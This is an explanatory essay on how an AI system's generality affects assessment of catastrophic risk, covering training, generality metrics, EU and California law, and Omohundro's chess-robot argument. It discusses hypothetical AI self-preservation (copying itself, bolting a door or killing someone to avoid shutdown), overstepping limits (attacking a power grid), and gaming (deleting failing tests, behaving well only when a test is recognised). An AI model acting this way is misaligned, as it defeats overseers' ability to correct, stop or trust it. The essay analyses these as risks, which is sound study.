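# How an AI system's generality affects the assessment of its catastrophic risk

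## What it means for an AI system to be general

The generality of an artificial intelligence (AI) system is the breadth of tasks that it can do or that people can adapt it to do. How well it does any one of them is a separate matter. Task-specific AI (narrow AI) performs one defined task or a small family of tasks, such as estimating travel times. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems "capable of performing a wide variety of tasks across different contexts". Its examples include chatbots, image generators, robot controllers and programs that operate a computer for their users.

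Generality matters for catastrophic risk because scenarios of AI catastrophe usually require one system to do several different kinds of task in sequence. In one scenario, a program breaks into the computers that control a country's electricity supply, copies itself to machines elsewhere so that nobody can switch it off, and cuts the power for weeks in midwinter, killing many thousands of people.

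A story in which an AI system breaks into a power station's computers is absurd if the system is the route planner in a delivery van. The planner takes a start and a destination and returns a list of roads, which can't break into a computer, and nothing in its training dealt with computers or power stations. The same story about a general-purpose model sold as a coding assistant may also be false, but it can't be dismissed for those reasons. The assistant writes programs, and products of this kind often run them as well. Its training text very likely covered networks, operating systems and electrical engineering. Rejecting the story now requires showing that the model is too weak at one of the steps or that it has no path to the machines in question, and both are factual claims that somebody has to check.

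### Three example systems

Three invented systems serve as test cases. The route planner combines a search over a road map with a model that predicts how long each stretch of road will take. The specialised molecule generator takes a list of wanted properties, such as binding to a certain protein, and proposes chemical structures that should have them. It is about as narrow as the route planner, but its outputs can matter far more because a chemist could make the substances it proposes. The coding assistant contains a general-purpose model, but its vendor presents it only for software work. Its product scope (the range of uses for which the vendor sells and presents it) is much smaller than the range of things the model can do.

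One real counterpart to the coding assistant is Anthropic's Claude Code, which Bengio and colleagues list among general-purpose AI agents (systems that use software tools to pursue a goal over many steps). The molecule generator is closer to the border between general-purpose and narrow systems. Bengio and colleagues also count AlphaFold 3 and other predictors of biological molecules as general-purpose, because a model trained to predict protein structure can also predict how proteins interact, find where small molecules bind and design new peptides. A molecule generator of that breadth would count too, but the one in the example does only one job.

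### How training makes a model narrow or general

*Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (Wang, Selbst and colleagues, 2026) describes supervised learning as the usual way to build a task-specific model. Engineers start with a task, collect inputs for it, pair each input with the right answer, and adjust the model's parameters (the numbers inside it that determine its output) until its predictions come close to those answers. For the route planner, an input might be a stretch of road, the hour and the weather, and the answer would be the number of minutes a recorded vehicle took. The model has no opportunity to learn anything the pairs leave out. Engineers usually have to build a new model from scratch for a new task.

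General-purpose models start from self-supervised learning, in which the correct answers come from the data itself. The training program hides a word in a text, often the next one, and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct word. It is about 0.69 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. This stage, which developers call pretraining, changes the model's parameters to lower the total penalty over an enormous body of text.

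A model can learn translation, arithmetic and programming through that procedure even though none of them is set as a task. Hanada (2026) explains how in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, a set of university lecture notes. OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on about 8 million documents from the internet. A few happened to contain translations. One quoted a man who disliked the word "perfume" and preferred the French, "parfum". A model that can translate will give "parfum" a high probability and so incur a small penalty. Because training reduces the penalty, it favours the ability to translate. It favours arithmetic and programming for the same reason when the text contains sums or code.

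The early results were weak. Hanada reports that GPT-2 correctly answered only about 4% of a set of factual questions, and about 63% of the small fraction on which it was most confident. Its successor, GPT-3, was more than a hundred times larger. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, describes tests in which the researchers stated each task purely in text, sometimes with a few worked examples, and changed no parameters. GPT-3 sometimes came close to models that others had tuned for the task. Although it had been trained to predict ordinary text, it could also write simple Python programs. This prompted OpenAI to train it further on a large collection of code, producing Codex, an early coding model.

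A system's generality depends more on the breadth of its training data than on the training method. Hanada notes that most language models before GPT-2 learned from a single kind of text, such as novels or news articles. Wang and colleagues likewise point out that developers build some self-supervised systems for one specific task. A molecule generator could learn by predicting the next symbol in written chemical formulas, just as a language model predicts words. It would learn the patterns of molecules but no English or Python, because its data contain neither.

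Pretraining alone does not make a usable product. A pretrained model may respond to a question with more questions, because some texts continue that way. Developers therefore train it further, first on examples of instructions with good responses, and then with rewards for answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, as in mathematics and coding. This further training can also improve performance on tasks it did not include. In an experiment that Hanada describes, researchers trained models on instructions that left out one type of task, such as translation, and then tested them on that type. Models with 68 and 137 billion parameters improved on it. Models with 8 billion or fewer got worse, perhaps because the training tasks used up their capacity.

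Wang and colleagues argue that a model remains general after its developer trains it further for one purpose, because this training, which they call fine-tuning, modifies a working model that still relies on the same broad internal representation. Their argument is based on how these models work, so we would have to test a particular coding assistant to find out how much it can still do outside coding.

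### Generality, capability, autonomy and access

Discussions of AI risk often confuse generality with three other properties. Capability is how well a system performs a task. Autonomy is how far it carries out steps without a person approving each one. Access to the world is what the system can reach and change, and it depends on the system's action space, the set of outputs or actions available to it. Action spaces range from very small, such as the legal moves in chess, to very large, such as all the commands that can be typed into a computer.

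A system can have a lot of one of the four properties and little of the others. GPT-2 had breadth, since it attempted translation, summaries and factual questions, but it did most of them badly and produced only text, on request. Google DeepMind's AlphaGo was capable enough to beat the best human players of the board game Go, but it could play only that game and affect nothing beyond the board. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives an example of a program with high autonomy that runs all day in the background without supervision, but whose only tool is a calculator. A simple program that can move all of a firm's money, but only to one fixed account and only after the treasurer clicks to confirm, would have access without the other three.

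*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) similarly rates four real systems on scales from 0 to 5. Its "efficacy" is close to access, since it combines how much a system can change its surroundings and how much those surroundings matter to people. Its "goal complexity" covers the planning part of capability.

| System | Generality | Goal complexity | Autonomy | Efficacy |
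|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

These ratings are the two authors' judgements about systems that are now old, and some could be disputed by a point, but the order of the rows is still informative. The self-driving car is less general than either chatbot but has the highest rating for both autonomy and efficacy, because it moves a heavy object through traffic on its own. A system also doesn't need a body to be general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Morris and colleagues, who proposed a widely used scale of generality in 2023, treat physical skills as adding to generality but not as necessary for it.

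Autonomy and access are also much easier to change than the other two. Feng and colleagues regard autonomy as a design decision that a developer can make separately from the system's capability. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a framework for organisations that use agents, likewise states that technical capability informs but does not determine how much autonomy an organisation should allow. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, gives the example of Claude Code, whose user can keep the default permissions or choose a mode that skips them, without changing the model.

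An agent's access depends on its tools, the functions it uses to read or alter something outside itself. Stein examined 177,436 publicly available tools and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that act on the outside world, for instance by editing files or sending messages, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The increase is clear enough, though the figures are approximate because people may not run the tools they download.

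A tool adds something only if the system can use it. A web browser would add nothing to the route planner, because none of the planner's outputs is a click or a web address, but it would expand the coding assistant's action space to include much of what a person can do online. This is the main way generality makes the other three properties more consequential.

### Model, system and product

A model is the trained network. A system is one or more models together with the parts that make them usable, such as an interface, filters, memory and tools. A product is what a company offers to customers under a name and a description. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the difference between a model and a system with GPT-5 and ChatGPT. GPT-5 is a model that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that joins several models to a chat window, web access and links to other applications. ChatGPT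 is also the product's name, which helps explain why people use the words interchangeably.

An assessor can use the distinction between model, system and product to decide where to look. Generality is mainly a property of the model, while access and autonomy are properties of the system. A filter that blocks certain requests is also part of the system, and it narrows what the system will do without changing the model. A product's scope may be narrower than what the underlying system can do. For example, a company may sell a customer-service chatbot that runs on another company's general-purpose system, with a sales page that mentions only refunds and delivery times.

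The three levels nearly coincide for the route planner, so a description of the product is also a fair description of the model. They differ for the coding assistant, where "It is a tool for programmers" correctly describes the product but not what the model knows about power stations or what the customer has connected to the assistant.

### Catastrophic risk and credible assessment

Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass deaths. Existential risk is the narrower risk of human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential if societies later recovered. The midwinter power cut is also catastrophic at most, so evidence for it would not by itself be evidence for extinction.

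A credible assessment of such a risk describes each step that leads to the harm, in order, and who or what takes it. An engineer can examine the claim that "the assistant finds a password in a file that it has permission to read, and the password opens the utility's network", but not the claim that "the AI gets out of control". The assessment also needs evidence for each step, because the harm can't happen as described if any necessary step fails. For example, proof that the model writes excellent code doesn't show that it can reach the network.

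Finally, the evidence has to come from a test or enquiry that could have had a different result. The experiment with the missing task type met this condition, and the smaller models did produce the opposite result. A vendor's product page doesn't meet it, because the vendor would describe the model as a coding tool whatever else it could do. A critic's reasoning also doesn't meet it if the critic takes a harmful answer as proof of danger and a refusal as proof that the model is hiding something.

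This standard is easier to meet for narrow systems. Wang and colleagues explain that a task-specific model has an obvious target for evaluation, a bounded set of inputs, and results that others can reproduce. Evaluators hold back some of the labelled data and compare the model's predictions with the known answers. A general-purpose model has no single task to measure it against, so evaluators use collections of sample problems, which often bear little resemblance to what people do with the model. Bengio and colleagues add that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. If a model behaves well only because it has recognised the test, the result is weak evidence of how it will behave in real use.

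## Establishing how general a system is

An assessor establishes how general a system is by finding out which model it contains, listing the tools and permissions attached to it, and then testing the model on tasks the vendor doesn't advertise.

The most common error is to skip this work and judge a system's generality from its product description. Vendors describe what customers will pay for, which makes the coding assistant look narrower than it is. A description can also overstate generality. A firm could call the route planner an "intelligent logistics platform" and lead buyers to think it can negotiate with suppliers, when it only returns a list of roads.

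### Finding the model inside the product

Barrett, Hendrycks and colleagues (2022), in *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, suggest a quick way to sort products. They wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology as it prepared a voluntary framework for managing AI risk. They expected most systems to fall clearly into one of three groups: large general-purpose platforms, narrow-purpose applications built on a platform, and small stand-alone systems. The route planner and the molecule generator stand alone. The coding assistant is built on a platform, so assessing it has to start with the platform's model.

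A sales page may not name that model, but technical documentation, contracts and settings menus are more likely to. A vendor in the European Union (EU) should usually have the information already. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the EU's AI Act, most companies that supply a general-purpose model must tell the firms building on it about its intended tasks, inputs and outputs, and training data. If the vendor won't name the model, the assessor should record the system's generality as unknown rather than low. Barrett and colleagues treat a missing assessment of generality as a reason to trust a system less.

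A product can also contain several models, and an update can add one. Suppose the route planner's vendor adds a chat window that passes drivers' questions to a general-purpose language model. The route search is as narrow as before, but the product now contains a model that can discuss power stations.

### Listing its tools and permissions

Barrett and colleagues recommend giving a system only the access to information, communication channels, and action space it needs. An inventory can use the same three headings. For the coding assistant, it might show that the model can read every file in a project folder, including one that holds passwords, download software from the internet, and run any command the programmer could run.

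They also suggest treating outbound channels as a high-risk factor, including the ability to submit a web form. Two installations of the coding assistant may have the same name and model, but only one may be able to send data to a website. The assessor therefore has to inventory the tools on the installed system, because the vendor's documentation can't list those a customer has added since.

### Testing beyond the advertised use

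The tests need a list of ways people might use the system that its vendor does not intend. Barrett and colleagues suggest compiling it by brainstorming, reading about how similar systems are used, and writing "misuse cases", as security professionals do. They also suggest involving both security staff and product developers, and repeating the exercise at least once a year. For large models, they suggest repeating it after training as well, because some abilities appear only then.

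The assessor then sets tasks at several levels of difficulty, some in the advertised field, some close to it and some far from it. For the coding assistant, the tasks could include repairing a program, explaining how a network is laid out, translating a letter and planning a chemistry experiment. The wording of each task also matters, because the same model can behave very differently on what seems to be the same task, as Wang and colleagues note.

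A system may fail a task because its model lacks the ability, because the model has learned to decline such requests, or because a filter in the product blocked the request. Only a lack of ability is evidence that the model is narrow. Where possible, the assessor should repeat the task on the same model through its developer's own interface, without the product vendor's instructions and filters.

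For the route planner, this whole stage takes minutes, because a request to translate a letter simply produces an error.

### Measuring generality apart from capability

Averaging a system's successes and failures across tests would mix its generality with its capability. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) separates the two using the difficulty of each task. In this account, a fully general system solves every task up to some level of difficulty, and that level is its capability.

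Let *h* stand for difficulty, and let ψ(*h*) be the share of tasks at that difficulty that the system solves. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(*h*) d*h*

A second integral gives more weight to success on harder tasks:

*M* = ∫ *h* ψ(*h*) d*h*

Spread and generality follow from these two:

*S* = √(2*M* − Ψ²) and Γ = 1/*S*

The subtraction makes the spread zero for a system that solves everything up to difficulty Ψ and nothing beyond it. For that system *M* equals Ψ²/2, the lowest value possible at that capability, so its generality is infinite. If a system with the same capability instead solves some hard tasks while failing easier ones, *M* rises and generality falls.

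Consider a test of 16 tasks, with one task at each of four difficulty levels in route planning, chemistry, programming and translation. A system we can call the generalist solves levels 1 and 2 in every domain. Another, the specialist, solves all four levels in chemistry and programming and nothing in the other two domains. Each solves 8 of the 16 tasks. If level 1 covers difficulties from 0 to 1, level 2 covers 1 to 2, and so on, the formulas give these results:

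| | Generalist | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Share solved at levels 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 1, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| Capability Ψ | 2 | 2 |
| *M* | 2 | 4 |
| Spread *S* | √(4 − 4) = 0 | √(8 − 4) = 2 |
| Generality Γ | infinite | 0.5 |
| Normalised generality γ | +1 | 0 |

The last row uses a version of the measure that runs from −1 to +1. A score of 0 means success doesn't depend on difficulty, and −1 means the system solves only the hardest tasks.

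Which system is more dangerous depends on the scenario. Only the generalist can carry out a scenario that needs simple work in all four domains, while one that needs only very hard chemistry requires the specialist. But the generalist is easier to predict. If a completely general system can solve a task, it can solve any easier one, so an assessor who knows its limit can rule out every step beyond it. The assessor can't infer from the specialist's success at level 4 in programming whether it can manage level 1 in translation.

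The score depends heavily on which domains the test includes. The specialist would solve everything on a test of only chemistry and programming, and so would get a perfect generality score, as would the route planner on a test of only routes. The measure can't replace the search for unadvertised uses, because evaluators need the results of that search to choose the test's domains.

Comparisons of Γ are also unreliable when systems differ in capability. A system that solved all four levels in programming alone would have a spread of about 1.73. This is lower than the specialist's spread, so the system would count as more general despite covering fewer domains. The normalised score is 0 for both. An assessor should report capability beside generality and keep the table of results by domain.

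How general a system appears also depends on how difficulty is defined. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 419 programs that classify iris flowers by their measurements. A type of decision tree was the most general when they defined a flower's difficulty by how many of its closest neighbours belonged to another species, but a different kind of program ranked first when they defined it by how many conditions were needed to tell the flower apart.

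Even so, the measure can detect narrowness that a total score does not show. In one experiment, 48 people and 12 computer programs worked on letter series, puzzles in which the solver must find a letter missing from a sequence. Two programs built around arithmetic progressions had high capability but were less general than most of the people. They solved difficult series that followed this kind of pattern but failed simple ones that didn't. MagicHaskeller, a program-writing system not designed for letter series, was close to the middle of the human group in both capability and generality.

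*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) argues that evaluators should measure generality instead of intelligence. It compares language models' scores on ARC-AGI, abstract puzzles that many people treat as a test of intelligence, with their scores on LMArena, where users vote for the answers they prefer. Models that did better on the puzzles did not necessarily do better with users. The comparison covers only a handful of tests, but it is a good reason not to accept a high puzzle score as evidence of generality.

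Their own formula for generality is less convincing. It measures how far the difficulties of the solved tasks spread around their average. In the 16-task example, a system that solved only the tasks at levels 3 and 4 would score the same as the generalist, even though it failed every easy task. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues' formula gives that system the lowest possible normalised score, −1.

### Uneven ability and general intelligence

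Other scales are meant to measure how close a system is to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across most intellectual work. *Levels of AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) classifies systems by performance and generality. Performance rises from "emerging" through "competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) to "superhuman", while generality is either narrow or general. The paper classifies AlphaFold as a superhuman narrow system and the 2023 version of ChatGPT as an emerging general one.

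The grid makes the same separation as the formulas, but it is easier to use because it relies on judgement. Its weakness is that it has only two positions. The generalist would count as general with modest performance, but the specialist, which is excellent in half the domains and useless in the rest, has no obvious place.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., October 2025) gives a finer breakdown. It takes ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human cognition, including mathematics, visual processing and memory, and weights them equally. A score of 100% would match a well-educated adult. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken, scored 57%. The ten separate scores are more informative than the total because they show, for example, that GPT-5 did well in mathematics but scored zero for storing new long-term memories. The total hides that gap, just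 as a total of 50% on the 16 tasks would hide the difference between the generalist and the specialist.

Researchers often describe AI models' abilities as "jagged", meaning that a model can do some hard tasks well and still fail at ones that seem easier. This happens partly because training data cover some kinds of work much better than others, and partly because correct answers are easier to reward in fields where a program can verify them. People's abilities are uneven too, but in familiar ways, so we expect someone who can prove a theorem to be able to count the chairs in a room. We can't safely assume the same of a model, so calling it general-purpose doesn't replace testing each ability that a catastrophic scenario requires. Lacking one of those abilities doesn't necessarily rule the scenario out either, because a tool may supply it. For example, a model that stores no new memories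 can still write notes to a file and read them later.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, objects to the idea of general intelligence. In December 2025 he argued that human intelligence is highly specialised and seems general only because we can't imagine the problems we are unable to think about. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree, but said that brains and large AI models can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

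LeCun is right that no real system can be equally good at every conceivable problem, and Hassabis conceded this. But their dispute matters little to an assessment of catastrophic risk. A system that attacked a power grid would need to be good at perhaps five or six kinds of task, all of which people already do, so its ability to solve problems no human has thought of wouldn't matter.

### Where the law draws the line

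Legislators have had to turn generality into a yes-or-no question. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's *General-purpose AI models*, counts a model as general-purpose if it "displays significant generality" and can do many different tasks well, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market". How a company describes or sells a model therefore doesn't affect whether it meets the definition, even if the company sells it only to programmers.

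The Act doesn't define "significant generality", but one of its recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) gives a rough indication. The European Commission quotes it in a set of questions and answers: models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general.

The Commission added a more precise test in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single calculations with decimal numbers) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. A model with a billion parameters would therefore exceed the threshold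 after about 17 trillion tokens.

The Commission's experts looked at eight existing models to set the threshold. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, these models had between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters and took between 7.5 × 10²² and 6.5 × 10²³ operations to train. The law firm Freshfields notes that the draft guidelines had set the threshold ten times lower, at 10²² operations.

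Computing power is an odd measure of breadth, since a developer can use any amount of it on one task. The Commission used it partly because it had no better measure. Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission Consultation on Draft General-Purpose AI Guidelines* reports that the EU's AI Office considered benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) "too immature" to classify models reliably.

The presumption can therefore be wrong in either direction, since a sufficiently general model qualifies even if it is below the compute threshold, and a narrow model above the threshold does not. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists models for transcription, image upscaling, weather forecasting and gaming as large but too specialised to qualify. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) adds a model that only reads text aloud, which doesn't qualify although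 it generates language and may exceed the threshold.

These examples help with clear cases. For borderline ones, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (from the law blog Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) complains that "significant generality" is still undefined, so companies have to examine their models' capabilities closely. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

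The Act sets a further threshold for what it calls systemic risk. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model matches the most advanced models if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's provider must then assess and reduce risks to public health, safety and society, although it may first contest this presumption.

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, combines a test of breadth with a higher compute threshold. It applies to "frontier models", which are foundation models trained using more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model is one that is trained on a broad data set, designed for generality of output, and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. It counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50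 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, which is far below the scale of the midwinter power cut.

Two other documents from 2023 also covered narrow systems that could be dangerous. President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a general reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but only 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. In the Bletchley Declaration, 28 countries and the EU attributed the most serious safety risks to highly capable general-purpose models, but also included "relevant specific narrow AI that could exhibit capabilities that cause harm".

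The three example systems come out as follows:

| Test | Route planner | Molecule generator | Coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: general-purpose model | No | No, even above 10²³ operations | Almost certainly |
| EU: presumed systemic risk | No | No | Only above 10²⁵ operations |
| California: frontier model | No | No | Only above 10²⁶ operations |

The route planner fails every part of both tests. If it had 10 million parameters and learned from 10 billion journey records, its training would have taken roughly 6 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/100,000 of the number needed for the EU's presumption. It also generates no language, and nobody can adapt it to other work.

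The molecule generator is outside both laws because it does only one job, however much computing power its developer used. The revoked US order might not have covered it either, because the order's lower threshold was for models that learn from biological sequences, and a generator of small molecules could learn from chemical formulas instead. Being outside these rules doesn't show that the generator's outputs are harmless.

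For the coding assistant, the answer depends on the model inside it. If that model took 10²⁴ operations to train, it would count as general-purpose in the EU but not as a frontier model in California. The duties fall mainly on the model's developer. Under the Commission's guidelines, a vendor that fine-tunes another developer's model becomes a provider of a general-purpose model only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, which few vendors would do. A vendor may therefore have no duties as a model provider even though its coding assistant contains a model with significant generality, and an assessor who checks only the vendor's legal status would miss that generality.

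### What a finding of high generality should lead to

Barrett and colleagues propose a deeper risk assessment for systems found to be highly general. The assessor would examine more uses beyond the intended one, look further ahead, and repeat the assessment more often. They want the initial check to be quick and easy, so that the many narrow systems take little effort and the few general ones get most of the attention. They reason that a general model can enter many sectors at once, may have abilities its developers did not expect, and could fail in the same way everywhere.

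Wang and colleagues doubt that generality is a good basis for regulation. Task-specific systems that people use to make decisions tend to raise similar concerns, such as whether a decision about a loan or a job was fair. The uses of a general-purpose model have much less in common. Bedtime stories, legal documents and code can each go wrong in a different way, so a rule that covers all of them has to ignore most of what makes each one risky. That leaves technical properties like model size and training compute. They conclude that such rules tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

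Compute thresholds are likely to be both too broad and too narrow. A threshold could cover a harmless climate model but miss a small model that spreads misinformation. Thresholds also encourage developers to look for ways around them, as seed producers did when the EU restricted crops altered by recombinant DNA technology. The producers instead used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations, which gave them similar crops outside the rules, possibly with equal or greater risks.

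The complaint that compute thresholds cover too many systems applies less to the EU and California tests, because both also require generality, a requirement a climate model would not meet. The complaint that they cover too few still applies, particularly in California, where the law does not cover a capable model trained with slightly less than 10²⁶ operations, however general it is.

Wang and colleagues make an exception for rules based on technical properties where rules about uses would be impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits of regulating outweigh the drawbacks. They say that general-purpose AI poses a risk of catastrophic harm and task-specific AI does not, and argue that it may be too late to act once such harm has happened. The claim about task-specific AI is too strong if a narrow model can help design a weapon, but the exception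 brings them close to Barrett and colleagues on catastrophic risks.

The two proposals also differ in purpose. Barrett and colleagues use generality to decide how much investigation a system needs, while Wang and colleagues mostly address what the rules should then require. If one general-purpose model runs both a shop's refund chatbot and a coding assistant with access to a utility's network, its generality is a good reason to look closely at both products. The refund chatbot might need only a check that it has no other tools, whereas the coding assistant would need someone to review every command it can run on that network.

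## Testing the claim that a program cannot act outside its task

The argument from scope is the inference that a system can't bring about a scenario that needs actions or knowledge outside its domain. People often use it to reject stories about AI catastrophes. It works for a route planner, which can't attack a power station because all it does is find roads, but it fails for a coding assistant. An old dispute about a chess-playing robot helps to explain why.

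### Omohundro's chess robot

In a paper on the motives of AI systems, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) asked whether a chess-playing robot could do any harm. He answered that unless its designers were very careful, it would resist being turned off, break into other machines to copy itself, and acquire resources regardless of who got hurt.

He explained his reasoning in a talk, whose transcript is Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2009), and added detail in *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013). It comes down to six premises:

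1. An intelligent system takes the actions in the world that are most likely to achieve its goal, whatever method its engineers used to build it.
2. A sufficiently powerful system acts as if it were maximising expected utility, where utility is a number for how desirable an outcome is.
3. The robot's utility depends only on how many games of chess it wins against good players.
4. The robot wins no games while it is off, so being off has very low utility.
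5. The robot has some action available that would make a shutdown less likely.
6. The robot can predict that the action would have this effect.

It follows that the robot takes the action. If the roboticist keeps trying to unplug it, the robot looks for a way to stop the roboticist permanently, because nothing in its utility function counts against murder. Omohundro doesn't list the last two premises separately, since they are part of what he means by an intelligent system, but they matter most for the argument from scope.

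The claim about expected utility comes from a theorem in economics. A system that doesn't maximise expected utility can lose resources and gain nothing by its own standards. Omohundro's example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. The traveller keeps paying for trips and never ends up better off. Omohundro expects that a system that can redesign itself will remove such flaws.

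The expected utility of an action *a* is the utility of each possible outcome *s*, multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action, and added up:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) U(*s*)

Suppose the robot will win 900 more games if it stays on, and there is an even chance that the roboticist will unplug it tonight before it wins any of them. If it does nothing, its expected utility is 0.5 × 900 = 450 wins. It could instead use the time it needs for ten of those wins to bolt the door to the room with the socket. If that cuts the chance of unplugging to 1%, its expected utility is 0.99 × 890, or about 881 wins. A robot that maximizes expected wins therefore bolts the door, even if it has no fear of death or hatred of roboticists.

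In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) made the argument simple enough for his nine-year-old nephew to explain to friends. If your goal is to play good chess, and you won't play any once you are turned off, then "you should try to keep yourself from being turned off". He makes the same argument for gathering resources, making copies of yourself and resisting changes to your goal. Omohundro allows for odd exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thinks they don't matter for most real systems.

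### The search-space reply

*The fantasies around “basic AI drives”*, a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems (REINS) research project at Utrecht University, calls Omohundro's argument a major mistake. The designers of a chess program define the set of possibilities it looks through, called its search space, and a method for searching it. For a chess program, that space is the game of chess.

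The REINS author first objects that only the designers of such a program have goals, but is willing to talk as if the program had them because engineers find it useful. The author's main argument is that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space in which its designers defined it. A tactic outside the game, such as threatening the opponent, therefore isn't a way for the program to win, however much computing power it has. The author concludes that the behaviour Omohundro describes is impossible by definition.

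The claim is correct for an ordinary chess engine. The engine stores where the pieces are, whose turn it is, and a few details such as whether a player may still castle. It lists the legal moves, works out the position after each one, lists the replies, and continues until it has a large tree of possible games. It then scores the positions at the ends of the branches and picks the move that leads to the best score against good replies.

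In the formula for expected utility, the outcomes *s* are then board positions and the actions *a* are legal moves. No board position represents the off switch, so the engine can't assign a value to staying on. Bolting a door isn't a legal move, so the engine never calculates what it would gain from it. A faster computer lets the engine search deeper, but it still searches only chess moves. Many engines also track the time left on the chess clock, but only to decide how long to search. Even a perfect chess engine would therefore do nothing to prevent someone from unplugging it in the middle of a winning game.

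"Impossible by construction" would be more accurate than "impossible by definition". The way programmers wrote the engine prevents it from resisting a shutdown, and anyone can check this by reading the code. Calling it a "chess program" doesn't guarantee that it can't resist, because someone could build a program that plays chess in a very different way.

### The argument in general form

The same reasoning applies beyond chess. A scenario requires a system to take an action because of its effect. The system can't do this if the action isn't available to it and it has no representation of the effect. A representation here means something inside the system that stands for the effect and influences what the system does next.

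A system may be able to take a dangerous action but have no representation of the harm it would do. Such a system can't cause that harm deliberately, but it can cause it by accident. For example, a spreadsheet macro (a small program inside a spreadsheet) that deletes old files has no representation of what losing them would mean. It can't set out to destroy a company's records, but it may still destroy them if someone types the wrong folder name.

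A chatbot without tools may be able to describe in detail what happens when a city loses power, but it can't send a command to the grid. It could contribute to a blackout only if a person or another program acted on its text. Whether a system is safe because it only gives advice, as Google Maps does, is a separate question.

For shutdown, the chess engine and the three example systems compare as follows:

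| System | What it represents | What it can output | Could it deliberately resist shutdown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Board positions and time left | Legal moves | No |
| Route planner | Roads and journey times | Lists of roads | No |
| Molecule generator | Chemical structures and their properties | Proposed structures | No |
| Coding assistant that can run commands | Much of what people write about, including computers | Any command its permissions allow | Its scope doesn't rule this out |

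The answer for the molecule generator applies only to shutdown and similar scenarios in which the system itself would have to act on a computer. A chemist could still make a poison that the generator proposed. The argument from scope doesn't apply to that scenario, because designing molecules is within the generator's domain.

### Where the argument stops working

Omohundro's chess robot is very different from a chess engine because only its goal is narrow. It knows that the roboticist exists and what the plug does. In the 2013 version, it would benefit from chess books and tutors, and might rob banks to pay for them. The argument depends on a machine that understands people, money and electricity, although the name "chess robot" suggests a simpler one.

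Omohundro added to the confusion by saying in his talk that his conclusions applied to almost every sufficiently powerful AI system, including all those discussed at the conference. REINS took this to include simple chess algorithms and rightly rejected the claim for them. But its objection depends on three features of a chess engine that a general-purpose system may not share.

A chess engine's designers defined its goal inside the search space, as a rule about board positions. People give a general-purpose model its task in ordinary language, so the goal can also cover methods they didn't have in mind. For example, "win this game" can include winning by cheating, as people have done. Similarly, a programmer who tells a coding assistant to "make all the tests pass" probably wants it to repair the program, but deleting the failing tests would also fit the words.

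A chess engine also has no model of the machine it runs on. A general-purpose model has very probably learned from text about servers, power supplies and AI systems. To resist a shutdown deliberately, it would also have to connect this knowledge to its own situation. For example, it might be able to explain what happens when an administrator stops a server but not recognize that it is running on that server. A coding assistant can make the connection during an ordinary job if it reads a list of running programs or a file that schedules a restart.

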